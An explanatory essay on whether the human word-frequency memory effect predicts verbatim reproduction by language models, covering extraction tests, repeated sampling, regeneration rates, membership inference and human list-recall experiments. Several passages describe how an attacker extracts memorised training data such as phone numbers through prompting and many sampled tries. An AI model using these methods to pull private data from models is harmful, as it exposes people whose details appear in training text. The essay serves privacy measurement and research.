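# Does the word-frequency effect in human memory carry over to verbatim reproduction by language models?

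## The comparison, and the two meanings of frequency in it

The word-frequency effect in memory is the tendency of people to remember common words and rare words differently. In its best-known form, people who have just studied a list of common words recall more of them than people who have studied a list of rare ones. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes reproduce a passage of their training text word for word, and they do so more often when the training text contains many copies of that passage. The two findings sound alike and might seem to follow from one rule, that more frequent material is remembered better. Such a rule would be useful because a company could estimate the risk that its model will reveal a private address by counting the copies of that address in its training data.

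Whether there is such a rule depends on what we mean by frequency and remembering. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers count the frequency of different things and test memory differently.

### Word frequency and two memory tests

Word frequency is how often a word occurs in a language. Researchers estimate it by dividing the word's count in a large collection of text by the total number of words in the collection, then multiplying by a million. A word that occurs 5,000 times in 50 million words has a frequency of 100 per million. *Jiwar*, a database covering 40 languages, gives this figure for words in subtitles. It also gives a logarithmic version, the Zipf scale, which runs from 1 for very rare words to 7 for the most common, mostly function words such as "the". Each step on that scale is a tenfold difference in frequency.

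In a free recall test, participants study a list, usually one word at a time, and then say or write as many of the words as they can, in any order and without hints. In a recognition test, they see studied and new words one at a time and judge whether each was on the list. Popov, So and Reder (2022) summarise the literature as showing that people recall common words better than rare ones but recognise them less well, and that the recall advantage tends to disappear when common and rare words are mixed in one list.

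### Training and the duplicate count

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, developers run the documents of a corpus (the whole body of training text) through it. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable next time. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a trained model may put more probability on "cat" than on "chair" or "moon". Training reduces the model's loss, an average over tokens that is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow.

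A model generates text using the same next-token prediction. Given a prompt, it computes probabilities for the next token, a decoding rule picks one, and the program appends it and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt yields the same output, apart from small effects of hardware and numerical precision. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another.

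When machine-learning researchers say that a model has memorised a passage, they mean that training on the passage has made the model assign that particular sequence an unusually high probability. The weights do not hold a separate file for each document. Lemley and Cooper find the term unfortunate because it brings to mind a student preparing for an exam, and they stress that it names a technical property. The shared vocabulary is therefore no evidence that the human and machine effects are the same. Models also do not memorise every passage in their training data. Prompted with a snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the entire book. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model produced other prose with some of the right characters.

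One possible way to tell such texts apart is by duplicate count, the number of times the same sequence occurs in the corpus. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted only exact matches, reasoning that an attacker who wants a social security number needs it exactly. They examined two collections of web text whose makers had already removed repeated documents. Both still contained millions of sequences that occurred ten or more times, and some that occurred tens of thousands of times, because quotations, paragraphs and advertisements are copied from page to page. Developers may also train the model on the whole corpus several times. After three passes, a sequence that occurs once in the corpus has had three presentations, but its duplicate count is still one.

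### Extraction

Extraction means getting a model to output a training sequence. The standard test gives a yes-or-no result and follows a definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A suffix *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model produces *s* when it is given the *k* tokens that precede *s* in the training corpus and always picks the most likely next token. For example, if the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues the prompt "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context (counting words instead of tokens for simplicity).

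Researchers commonly use a prefix of 50 tokens and require an exact match on the next 50. In Carlini and colleagues' corpus, 50 tokens came to about 25 words. Both lengths affect the result. On a sample weighted towards heavily duplicated text, the largest model they tested completed 33% of sequences correctly from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450, so a claim that a passage is "extractable" is incomplete without the prefix length, *k*.

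The length of the suffix matters for a different reason, which is that a model can correctly produce a short continuation that was not in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training corpus is public, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and of 5,000 comparable passages from entries dated after the training data ended. With suffixes of 10 tokens, the model reproduced the suffix for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent successes could occur without memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the 0.04% turned out to be text that was in the corpus.

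A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, but this objection largely doesn't apply to it. A short match is doubtful evidence of memorisation when the text is predictable, and private numbers mostly are not. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in language models, point out that a model is unlikely to produce a personal identifier by invention or reasoning. A blind guess at seven digits has a one in ten million chance of being right.

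### Extraction by repeated sampling

Greedy decoding gives a model one attempt at a passage, and a single wrong token makes that attempt fail. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case in the model Pythia 12B. For the first 36 tokens of the suffix, the model's most likely token was the right one. At the 37th, the right token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding diverged from the passage and did not return to it. The standard test therefore records the passage as safe. Under sampling, the same model produced the whole suffix on 16.2% of tries, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

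The alternative is to ask how likely the sequence is to appear in a given number of tries. Let *p* be the probability that one try produces it. One try then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The sequence therefore appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each try succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, the chance that all *n* = 1,000 tries fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. Raising that to 95% takes about 3,000 tries. Researchers can calculate *p* without running any of these tries, because it is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive correct tokens, and a single pass over the text gives all of them.

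The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction, so whether a passage is extractable depends on how the model is queried. Suppose the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.87. Greedy decoding will always reproduce the passage, because the correct token is the most likely one at every step. But the probability of sampling all 50 correct tokens is 0.87 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.001, so a user who samples from the full set of probabilities will get the passage about once in a thousand tries.

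Hayes and colleagues do not set a limit on how many tries should count, since a developer might tolerate easy extraction of stock phrases but not of personal details. They note that an attacker can often check a phone number or a card number against an outside source, in which case wrong answers along the way barely hinder the attack. A sequence with *p* = 10⁻²¹ would take some 3 × 10²¹ tries, and Cooper and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to call such a sequence extractable. They reserve the term for a sequence whose probability clearly exceeds that of comparable new text and which will almost certainly appear within a realistic number of tries. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of it could be extracted within 100,000 tries.

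An exact match is also a strict standard. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of a model generating the exact suffix at 14% per try. Also counting two versions with small differences raises the chance to 36%. A reader would hardly notice such differences in a novel, but one wrong digit makes a phone number useless.

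### Regeneration rate and membership inference

Extraction tests give the model the beginning of the passage. The regeneration rate is how often a training sequence appears in text that the model generates without such a prompt. Kandpal and colleagues generated large amounts of text, counted the training sequences in it, and scaled the counts to an output as large as the corpus. On that scale, a model that had memorised its corpus perfectly would produce a sequence that occurs ten times in the corpus about ten times.

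To reproduce a passage unprompted, a model must first generate its beginning and then continue it correctly, so the two probabilities multiply. An extraction test supplies the beginning, which sets the first probability to one. A message that the model completes perfectly in such a test may still have a regeneration rate near zero, because the model rarely generates its beginning unprompted. The regeneration rate is closer to free recall in humans, while extraction resembles a test in which the experimenter reads out half a sentence and asks for the rest.

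In membership inference, the tester already has a candidate text and judges from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data, so the model does not have to reproduce anything. A common sign is a loss lower than one would expect for text of that kind. The human counterpart is recognition. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) distinguishes membership inference, for which an outsider needs a candidate text, from extraction, which requires a long enough prefix and some way to check that the output is genuine. As Hartmann and colleagues observe, a correct "yes" shows that the model retains something about the text, but not what it retains. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found no correlation between the success of membership inference and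 that of extraction, so one measure cannot substitute for the other.

### Three claims

With the terms fixed, the comparison between people and models comes down to three claims:

1. Frequent items are learned earlier.
2. Frequent items are reproduced more.
3. Therefore the duplicate count tells us the extraction risk of a sensitive passage.

Even if frequent items are learned earlier and reproduced more, in both people and models, that would be an average over many items, while the conclusion after "therefore" is about one passage, which may occur only once. Duplicate counts can't be used to tell which of the passages that occur once are at risk. "Items" also means words in the psychology but passages in the privacy question.

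### Frequency of the parts, repetition of the whole

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a corpus contains, once, the message "I am at home now, so call me on 555-0142 and we can talk about the house." Nearly every word in it is among the most common in English. The same corpus contains a software licence, pasted at the top of 100,000 code files and full of words most people seldom meet, such as "sublicense", "indemnify" and "merchantability". The message has the higher word frequency, but the licence has the higher duplicate count. Anyone who ranks the two texts by word frequency will expect a model to reproduce the message more easily, while anyone who ranks them by duplicate count will expect the licence to be easier.

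The number of copies of a passage and the frequency of its words barely affect each other. Every copy of the licence adds to the count of the words in it, but in a corpus of a trillion words, 100,000 copies add only 0.1 per million to the frequency of a word that the licence uses once. Likewise, people can write "home" and "call" a billion more times without producing a second copy of the message. The message is sensitive because of the order of seven digits, which a word-frequency table does not record. The two measures coincide only when the passage is a single word.

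Psychologists keep the two meanings of frequency apart in their experiments. Festag, Tarantini and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancy attribution depends on retrieval context*, gave participants common and rare German words to study, showing one list three times and playing another once. On the account they describe, the common words were already familiar from "a lifetime of experience" before the experiment began. The experimenters controlled only the number of repetitions. If the duplicate count has a counterpart in such a study, it is this number, since both count repetitions of the material being tested.

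Even that counterpart is only a loose match. Participants in a word-list experiment usually know the words already and have to remember that those words were on this particular list. A model that completes the phone message has to produce a string of digits that it could have got only from that message.

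## How word frequency and repetition affect human memory

The recall advantage of common words is easiest to find in pure lists, where the words are all common or all rare, rather than in mixed lists, which contain both. In *Word frequency and list composition effects in associative recognition and recall*, Clark and Burchett (1994) compared the two kinds of list. Their common words occurred at least 50 times per million and their rare words at most 4 times. Forty-nine students studied three lists of 40 word triples: one of common words, one of rare words, and one in which half the triples were common and half rare. Each triple stayed on the screen for seven seconds. After 30 seconds of mental addition, the computer showed one or two words of a triple and the student typed the rest. This is cued recall, which, unlike free recall, gives participants part of what they studied.

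The students recalled 17% of the common words and 9% of the rare ones from the pure lists. They recalled 14% and 13% from the mixed list, so the advantage for common words nearly disappeared. In a second experiment, which used word pairs and separate groups for pure and mixed lists, the advantage was 13 percentage points with pure lists and 5 with mixed lists.

Neath and Quinlan (2021), in *The item/order account of word frequency effects*, found the same result in a test of memory for order. They showed online volunteers six words for one second each, then listed the six alphabetically and asked the volunteers to click on them in the original order. One group of 20 saw pure lists, and another group of 20 saw lists in which common and rare words alternated.

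| Source | Test | Common, pure list | Rare, pure list | Common, mixed list | Rare, mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Burchett | Cued recall, triples | 17% | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| Clark and Burchett | Cued recall, pairs | 25% | 12% | 26% | 21% |
| Neath and Quinlan | Putting words in order | 74% | 66% | 69% | 69% |

In the experiment with pairs, people recalled rare words much better when those words were mixed with common ones. Mixing made almost no difference to how well they recalled the common words.

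Free recall results are similar but vary more. In their review *Frequency effects in recognition and recall*, Popov and Reder report that people usually recall common words from all-common lists best and rare words from all-rare lists worst. Recall in mixed lists falls in between, and is about equally good for common and rare words. Recall also declines gradually as the share of rare words rises. In one experiment they review, people recalled most from lists with only common words, less when a quarter of the words were rare, and least when three quarters were.

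Researchers disagree about how often people recall rare words better than common ones when a list mixes the two. Neath and Quinlan say this reversal is the most frequent result in free recall, while Popov and Reder say most experiments find no difference. Popov and Reder have the better evidence, because a 2007 meta-analysis by Ozubko and Joordens pooled the mixed-list experiments and also found no difference. Individual experiments have found an advantage for rare words, an advantage for common words, or no difference. Criss, Aue and Smith (2011), for example, found that common words kept their advantage in mixed lists when participants had a paired word as a cue.

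*Phrase frequency effects in free recall*, by Jacobs, Dell and Bannard, found no effect of word frequency. Thirty people studied four mixed lists of 22 nouns, ranging from common words such as "car", "book" and "world" to rare ones such as "parasol", "sleuth" and "crevice". Recall of individual nouns ranged from about 25% to 70%, but a noun's frequency did not predict how often it was recalled.

List composition also affects memory for things other than words. Karlsen and Snodgrass (2004) found that people recalled pictures rated as familiar better than those rated as unfamiliar in pure lists, but recalled both equally well in mixed lists. Other memory effects depend on mixed lists. McDaniel and Bugg (2008), in *Instability in memory phenomena*, point out that when a list mixes the two kinds of item, people recall bizarre items better than ordinary ones, and actions they carried out themselves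 better than actions they watched. These advantages disappear or reverse in pure lists. Recall of an item seems to depend quite generally on what else the person had to learn at the time.

### The mirror effect in recognition

In recognition tests, people usually do better with rare words than with common ones. In *Déjà vu experiences in healthy subjects are unrelated to laboratory tests*, the 206 participants correctly called 88% of the studied rare words "old" (the hit rate), compared with 76% of the studied common words. They wrongly called 21% of the new rare words "old" (the false-alarm rate), compared with 31% of the new common words. This combination of a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate for rare words is called the mirror effect.

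An earlier recognition experiment used the same nouns as Jacobs and colleagues, and the hit rate was 35% lower for the most common nouns than for the least common. The contrast with recall therefore does not come from using different words in the two tests.

Experimenters have also produced the mirror effect by controlling how often people see an item. This is evidence that frequency itself contributes to the effect, since common words also differ from rare ones in meaning, length and much else. Popov and Reder describe studies in which people saw some invented words, or some unfamiliar Chinese characters, more often than others before the memory test. The items they had seen more often were then harder to recognise as members of a particular list. Repetition can therefore make it harder to remember where one met an item.

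Rare words are not always recognised better than common ones. People recognise extremely rare words, which occur less than once in four million words, worse than moderately rare ones, perhaps because they barely know them. *The Shape of Things to Come* (Hemmer and Criss, 2013) treated frequency as a continuous scale and found a U-shaped curve, with higher hit rates for very rare and very common words than for those in between. *The role of speech style, frequency, and density in recognition memory* found no overall frequency effect for spoken words. Rare words had an advantage only when something else, such as clear pronunciation, also made them easy to remember.

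Several experimental conditions remove the difference in hit rates but still leave common words with more false alarms, which suggests that the two halves of the mirror effect have different causes. The difference in hit rates disappears when people study each word for only 250 milliseconds, and it reverses at 150 milliseconds. It also disappears when people's attention is divided during study, or when they are given midazolam, a drug that temporarily prevents people from storing new associations. Many psychologists conclude that people answer "old" either because they recollect studying the word or because it feels familiar. Common words feel familiar whether or not they were on the list. Recollection requires a link between the word and the list, which people can form only with enough time and attention.

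Rare words lose their advantage when people have to recognize combinations of words. Clark and Burchett showed another group of students whole triples and asked whether the three words had appeared together or whether one came from a different triple. The students had studied all the words, so they could not answer from familiarity with single words. When each list contained only common or only rare words, the students correctly accepted 70% of the intact common triples and 63% of the intact rare ones. They wrongly accepted 25% of the rearranged common triples and 30% of the rearranged rare ones. Mixing common and rare words in a list did not reduce this advantage for common words.

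The rule that frequency helps recall and hurts recognition is therefore too simple. Popov and Reder propose that the effect depends on whether the experimenter presents the item itself at the test. A common word is easier to retrieve from other cues, such as the thought of the list or the word's partner in a pair, but it is a poor cue for finding one particular memory because it leads to so many others. Accordingly, in cued recall, the frequency of the word people must produce matters a good deal, while the frequency of the cue word matters little or not at all.

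### Frequency as a continuous variable, and Bayesian surprise

Most of these experiments compare common words with rare ones, but laboratories draw the line between them in different places. Lohnas and Kahana (2013) instead sorted the words in their mixed lists into ten bins, from rarest to most common. In *Word frequency effects found in free recall*, Musca and Chemero (2022) liken the resulting curve to a check mark. Recall was high in the lowest bin, fell to its minimum in the second, rose from the third onwards and peaked around the tenth. Popov and Reder call the pattern U-shaped, with recall worst for the words in between, though the minimum is close to the rare end.

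A curve like this could explain why experiments with mixed lists disagree, since the result depends on which bins are compared. Comparing the second bin with the tenth will show that common words are easier to recall, but comparing the first with the third may show the opposite. Some pairs of bins on either side of the dip will show no difference.

Musca and Chemero doubt that frequency itself produces the curve. Most of the different words in a language are rare. Of the 24,530 French singular nouns in their database, about half have a frequency below 1.7 per million. They argue that people who have used French all their lives have brains tuned to these proportions. No list short enough for an experiment can reproduce them, so a word will often appear where the brain had predicted a rarer one. The mismatch triggers a signal, which they call Bayesian surprise, that makes the word on the screen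 at that moment more memorable.

They cannot measure this signal directly, so they calculate an index for each word from the words that preceded it:

index = log₁₀(√*L* × *w* / *S*)

*L* is the share of the language's nouns with frequencies between the closest lower frequency already on the list and that of the current word, *w* is the width of that interval, and *S* is the current word's share of the words on the list. For example, a list of 30 words might open with *plongeur* ("diver", 1.69 per million) and continue with *cercle* ("circle", 42.43 per million). The interval for *cercle* is 40.74 wide and contains 6,204 of the 24,530 nouns, so the index is log₁₀(√(6,204/24,530) × 40.74 × 30), or about 2.79. *Oie* ("goose", 5.2 per million) comes later in the list, when the closest lower frequency is 5.14. Only 29 nouns fall in that interval, and the index is −1.21. On this theory, people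 are more likely to recall *cercle* than *oie*.

Musca and Chemero tested the index in two new experiments with mixed lists. In the first, which had only 14 participants, the index predicted recall but word frequency did not. In the second, 45 students studied 34 nouns each. Word frequency predicted recall when it was the only word property in the statistical model, but the index predicted it better, and adding frequency to the model with the index made that model worse. By the usual approximation from their reported fit scores, the data are about 43 times more probable under the index model than under the frequency model.

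This is evidence that the composition and order of a list matter in ways that a frequency table cannot capture, but it does not show that frequency plays no part. The index partly reflects frequency, since a common word early in a list will usually have a wide interval below it, and in both experiments the index correlated at about 0.5 with the logarithm of frequency. The materials were 72 easily pictured French nouns, and neither experiment used pure lists, where the advantage of common words is most reliable. For pure lists, Musca and Chemero offer a calculation on two imaginary lists of three words, in which common words score much higher, largely because their intervals are hundreds of units wide.

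### Item information and order information

Clark and Burchett's experiments provided evidence against two simpler explanations of the mixing effect. Mixing left recognition unchanged, but it should have helped rare words on every test if they stood out among common ones and drew more attention. The second explanation is that people rehearse common and rare words together, so the common ones become cues for the rare ones. Clark and Burchett made such rehearsal unlikely by never putting both kinds in one triple, yet mixing still removed the advantage.

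DeLosh and McDaniel (1996), in *The role of order information in free recall*, proposed an explanation that psychologists call the item/order account. It runs as follows:

1. An unusual word draws attention to itself, so people store more about the word and less about its place in the sequence. With common words they have attention to spare for the sequence.
2. In free recall of unrelated words, people tend to follow the order in which they studied them. Knowing the order helps them get from one word to the next.
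3. In a pure list of common words, people know the order well. In a pure list of rare words they know it badly, so they recall fewer words.
4. In a mixed list, how well people know the place of a word depends partly on its neighbours. Order memory evens out between the two kinds, and the rare words, about which people have stored more, come out ahead.

Recognition makes little use of order, so rare words should do better there whatever the list, as they usually do.

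DeLosh and McDaniel's results matched these predictions, including equal order memory for rare and common words in mixed lists and better recall of the rare ones. Merritt, DeLosh and McDaniel's *Effects of word frequency on individual-item and serial order retention* confirmed that order memory becomes equal in mixed lists. It also found the predicted pattern of order memory and recall when people learned the order only incidentally. The account depends on this result because free-recall instructions do not ask people to learn the order.

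Free recall is still an awkward test because nobody can be sure how much people rely on order in it. Neath and Quinlan therefore used tasks that require memory for order. In serial recall, participants type the words in the order they were presented. In the reconstruction test described earlier, they are given the words and have to restore the order. With pure lists, performance should be better for common words on both tasks. With mixed lists, it should be better for rare words in serial recall, where people must still come up with the words, and equal for the two kinds in reconstruction, where the words are on the screen.

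Most of these predictions held. In serial recall of pure lists, people put 61% of the common words and 42% of the rare ones in the right place, and in reconstruction of mixed lists they did equally well on both, as expected. But three earlier studies had also found no difference in serial recall of mixed lists, where the account predicts an advantage for rare words. Neath and Quinlan suggest that people may attend more closely to order when they know they will have to reproduce it, which would make that advantage smaller than the account assumed. The account also predicts a rare-word advantage in free recall of mixed lists, which is doubtful if the meta-analysis is right that mixing usually removes the advantage of common words without reversing it.

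Neath and Quinlan also found an effect of block order that no theory of word frequency had led them to expect. When volunteers studied a block of pure rare lists before a block of pure common lists, they reconstructed the order of common words better, 68% to 55%. When the common lists came first, the scores were 61% and 60%. A second experiment, with different words and a looser test, gave the same result. Neath and Quinlan suspected that people expect reconstruction to be easy and that a difficult first block makes them try harder. In a final experiment, participants learned only after each list whether they had to reconstruct the order or recall the words. With the harder recall test always possible, the advantage of common words appeared in both block orders. Neath and Quinlan have since seen the same pattern with concrete and abstract words, so it probably reflects how people approach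 the test more than word frequency.

### A limited resource for storing new memories

Popov and Reder (2020) keep the idea that rare words take more resources to process but drop the special role of order. On their account, storing any new memory uses a limited pool of working-memory resources that takes time to refill. The stronger an item's existing representation in long-term memory, the less of the pool it uses. Common words have strong representations, so storing them and linking them with other words or with the occasion uses little of the pool. A rare word uses more, and if the pool is low, the resulting memory is weak or does not form at all.

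A list of only rare words therefore keeps draining the pool, while a list of only common words leaves it fairly full. In a mixed list, the rare words benefit from neighbours that use little of the pool and the common words suffer from neighbours that use more, which narrows the difference between the two. In recognition, according to this account, a common word is linked to many earlier occasions, which compete with the one the experimenter asks about. Rare words have fewer competing links, so they are easier to use as a cue, although they are harder to store. Diana and Reder had already argued for this combination in *The Low-Frequency Encoding Disadvantage*, based on four experiments. In one, people read aloud words printed over pictures, and later they recognised a picture more often if the word on it had been common.

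The account predicts that a rare word, by draining the pool, should impair memory for whatever comes next, even when that next item is itself easy. Nobody had looked for this effect before Popov and Reder reanalyzed nine existing data sets and found that people remembered an item better when a common or well-learned item had preceded it. The effect built up over several preceding items and faded once three or four others came in between. It appeared in five of the seven data sets that allowed a simple comparison of strong and weak predecessors. It occurred in both recall and recognition, and the item/order account has no obvious way to explain it. Experiments on serial recall are consistent with this effect, since people do better on a list whose first half is common and second half rare than on the reverse arrangement.

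Anything that makes words harder to store should impair memory for rare words most. The effects of hurried study and divided attention on recognition are consistent with this prediction, but there is less support for it in recall. Only one study of free recall varied both presentation pace and word frequency, and it filled the pauses at the slower pace with counting, which added distraction and delay. The corresponding evidence for cued recall is an unpublished experiment with 24 people.

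Popov and Reder say that theirs is the only model that reproduces all the findings in their review. That is a considerable achievement, but they compiled the list of findings themselves, and they infer the resource from memory performance without measuring it separately. The model also has difficulty with the check-mark curve, because a resource demand that simply declines with frequency doesn't explain why the rarest words are recalled better than slightly more common ones. According to Musca and Chemero, every existing model assumes that recall either rises or falls steadily with frequency.

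Word frequency may have only a modest effect on memory compared with other properties of words. In *Predicting which words get recalled*, Rubin and Friendly (1986) found that the best predictors of recall for 925 nouns were availability (roughly, how readily a word comes to mind), imagery and emotional force.

### Repeated phrases

These theories all concern how a lifetime of exposure to a word affects memory for a single new encounter with it. Strengthening the tested material itself is a closer counterpart to adding duplicates, and there is some evidence that it works differently. When a list mixes words that people study for longer with words they study briefly, the gap in recall between the two widens. Clark and Burchett noticed that mixing common and rare words instead narrows the gap between those. Extra study time is not quite the same as repetition, but the contrast is evidence against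 treating a common word simply as one that has been studied more.

The frequency of whole phrases is closer to the duplicate count because it measures how often a particular sequence occurs. Arnon and Snider (2010) measured how quickly people could decide whether four words made a possible phrase. According to the review *Models of Language and Multiword Expressions*, people decided faster when the phrase was more frequent. The effect was continuous across the frequency range, with no threshold. Janssen and Barber (2012), in *Phrase Frequency Effects in Language Production*, found something similar in speech. Spanish and French speakers described coloured drawings with phrases such as "red car", and they began sooner when the phrase was more common. The frequency of the object's name made no difference.

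These experiments show that people keep track of word sequences, but they measure speed. Jacobs and colleagues tested memory. They chose 72 adjective–noun phrases, such as "critical condition" and "horrible mistake", in such a way that the frequency of the phrase was unrelated to the frequency of the words in it. Forty students studied the phrases in lists of 18 and wrote down as many as they could, including single words when they had lost the other half. The analysis separated two probabilities:

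- *p*, the probability of recalling at least one word of the phrase;
- *q*, the probability of recalling both words, given that the person recalled at least one.

The probability of producing the complete phrase is then *p* × *q*. Common phrases were not detectably more likely than rare ones to come to mind (*p*), but once people recalled part of a common phrase, they were more likely to recall the rest (*q*). This second effect only just reached statistical significance in this experiment. It recurred with 40 new participants, even though they were told to remember the words separately and write each one on its own line. In a third experiment, 79 people studied a different set of phrases at their own pace. Both probabilities were higher for common phrases, although people had spent less time studying them.

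Jacobs and colleagues explain the effect on *q* by redintegration, the completion of a partial memory from long-term knowledge. People have heard "alcoholic beverages" so often that one word brings the other to mind. Some psychologists explain the recall advantage of single common words in the same way. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* expresses the idea using Bayes's theorem. The probability of reconstructing an item is proportional to its prior probability, which reflects long-term knowledge, multiplied by how well the item fits what remains of the memory. The prior therefore has more influence when less of the memory remains. This theory suits phrases better than single words. It has trouble explaining word-frequency effects in mixed lists, because a word's prior should not depend on the words around it.

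This result resembles extraction more than any other human result so far, and it shares the problem of predictable continuations. A person who remembers "alcoholic" and writes "beverages" may have remembered the second word from the list or may have supplied the most likely continuation. Completing a common phrase is therefore weaker evidence that the person remembers the list than completing a rare one, such as "psychic nephew" from the third experiment.

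Familiarity and memory also differ in phrase recognition. In an earlier study by Jacobs and other colleagues, people were more likely to say they had seen a phrase if it was common, whether or not they had seen it. Phrase frequency did not affect how well they told old phrases from new ones, but they did better when the noun was rare.

### Repeated texts and objects

Repetition can produce verbatim memory. In an experiment that Sumby published in 1963, people repeatedly studied a list of 15 words, with a recall test after each round, until they could recall the whole list. They needed fewer rounds when the words were common, but they also learned the lists of rare words. Outside the laboratory, many people can recite texts that they learned at school or in church. David Rubin studied such recitation in *Very Long-Term Memory for Prose and Verse* (1977), using texts that American students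 were likely to know, including the 23rd Psalm and the Preamble to the US Constitution. The students had retained the texts as sequences in which each part led to the next. They mostly started at the beginning and kept close to the exact wording, and when memory failed, they tended to stop rather than paraphrase the rest.

In Sumby's experiment people were trying to learn the words, and people who can recite a psalm have usually said it aloud many times. Without such practice, people may remember little of what they have seen many times. Nickerson and Adams, in *Long-Term Memory for a Common Object* (1979), asked American adults to draw both sides of a one-cent coin from memory. Of eight main features, such as the direction of Lincoln's profile and the position of the date, the typical participant put only three in the right place. In a recognition test, other participants saw 15 drawings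 of the coin, only one of them accurate, and fewer than half picked the right one. These people had handled pennies for most of their lives, but they only needed to tell a penny from other coins to spend it, and colour and size are enough for that.

Bekerian and Baddeley, in *Saturation Advertising and the Repetition Effect* (1980), studied how well people remembered verbal information that had been repeated many times. In 1978 the BBC was about to move its radio stations to new wavelengths, and it advertised them for weeks in announcements, jingles and leaflets. Bekerian and Baddeley estimated from listening habits that their participants had heard the information more than a thousand times. Most knew that a change was coming and could give its date, but very few could give the new wavelengths.

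The wavelengths, like a phone number, were digits that nobody could guess from the surrounding words. Most listeners did not learn them even after a thousand presentations, presumably because they had no use for the numbers while listening and never tried to recall them. The number of times a person has heard a string is therefore not enough to tell how well they remember it. However, we can't conclude that the repetition was useless, because there was no comparison group that had heard the announcements only ten times.

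People reproduce frequent items more only under particular conditions. Common words are dependably easier to recall than rare ones when the two are not mixed, and a common phrase is easier to complete from one of its parts. The advantage shrinks or disappears when common words are mixed with rare ones, and it reverses when people have to recognise single words. Repeated exposure can produce verbatim recall, especially when people practise producing the material, but even many exposures do not guarantee it. Human memory therefore offers no general law of frequency to apply to language models, and any claim about how the number of copies affects verbatim reproduction has to rest on evidence from the models.

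## How reproduction rises with the number of copies

Two studies published in 2022 are the best-known evidence that more copies lead to more verbatim reproduction. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often training text appeared in what models generated without a prompt. Carlini and colleagues gave models the beginnings of passages and checked whether they completed them word for word. Both found a large effect, but their curves have different shapes, and neither gives the risk for a single passage.

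### Unprompted generation

Kandpal and colleagues used models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights, which is very small by today's standards. The training data were two collections of web text, 39 and 750 gigabytes in size. They measured how often the models regenerated 100-character strings from the training data, grouping the strings by how many times each appeared there. Only about one in a thousand 100-character stretches of output matched the training data.

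On average, a string with 10 copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one copy. To see how steep that is, suppose that the regeneration rate *r* follows a power law:

*r*(*d*) = *c* × *d*^*b*

Here *d* is the duplicate count and *c* is the rate for a string with a single copy. Going from 1 copy to 10 multiplies the rate by 10^*b*. If 10^*b* is about 1,000, then *b* is about 3, and doubling the number of copies multiplies the rate by about 2³, or 8. The rate per copy is then about 100 times higher with ten copies than with one.

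For the perfectly memorising model described earlier, which produces each string as often as it occurs in the corpus, *b* would be 1. A model that generated every string at, for instance, 1% of that rate would still keep the same proportions. The real models fell short of the perfect rate at every count, and by the most for strings with few copies, although Kandpal and colleagues say one would expect them to keep the proportions.

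An exponent of 3 can't hold at all counts. Suppose, for illustration, that a string with one copy appears on average 0.0001 times in an output as large as the corpus. With an exponent of 3, a string with 10 copies would appear 0.1 times, and one with 100 copies would appear 100 times, which is already the perfect rate. With 1,000 copies, it would appear 100,000 times, a hundred times the perfect rate. The real models stayed below the perfect rate, so their curves must flatten somewhere. The exponent of 3 describes the step from 1 copy to 10.

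Some of the steepness probably comes from the test, since extra copies can make a model more likely both to generate the beginning of a string and to continue it correctly. If ten times as many copies make the beginning ten times as likely, the continuation only has to become 100 times as likely for the whole string to become 1,000 times as likely. Kandpal and colleagues did not measure the two steps separately.

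The steep rise appeared with longer strings, larger models, several sampling methods and at earlier points in training. Training for twice as many passes over the corpus roughly tripled the regeneration rate at all duplicate counts, much less than the eightfold increase that an exponent of 3 implies for doubling the copies of one string. The increase was probably smaller because an extra pass also repeats all the other text, so the string's share of the training data stays the same.

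### Completing a passage from its beginning

Carlini and colleagues mainly studied the GPT-Neo family, four models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. A random sample of the Pile would have contained very few heavily copied passages, so they sorted sequences into narrow bands by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 sequences from each band for each of several lengths. They then ran the standard extraction test, using everything before the last 50 tokens of each sequence as the prompt.

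Models rarely completed sequences that had only a few copies. From there, the extractable share rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the duplicate count, up to about 900 copies:

share = *A* + *B* × log₁₀ *d*

On such a line, going from 10 copies to 100 adds as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000. The first step takes 90 extra copies and the second takes 900, so each extra copy adds less as the count grows. In Kandpal and colleagues' results, each extra copy added more as the count grew.

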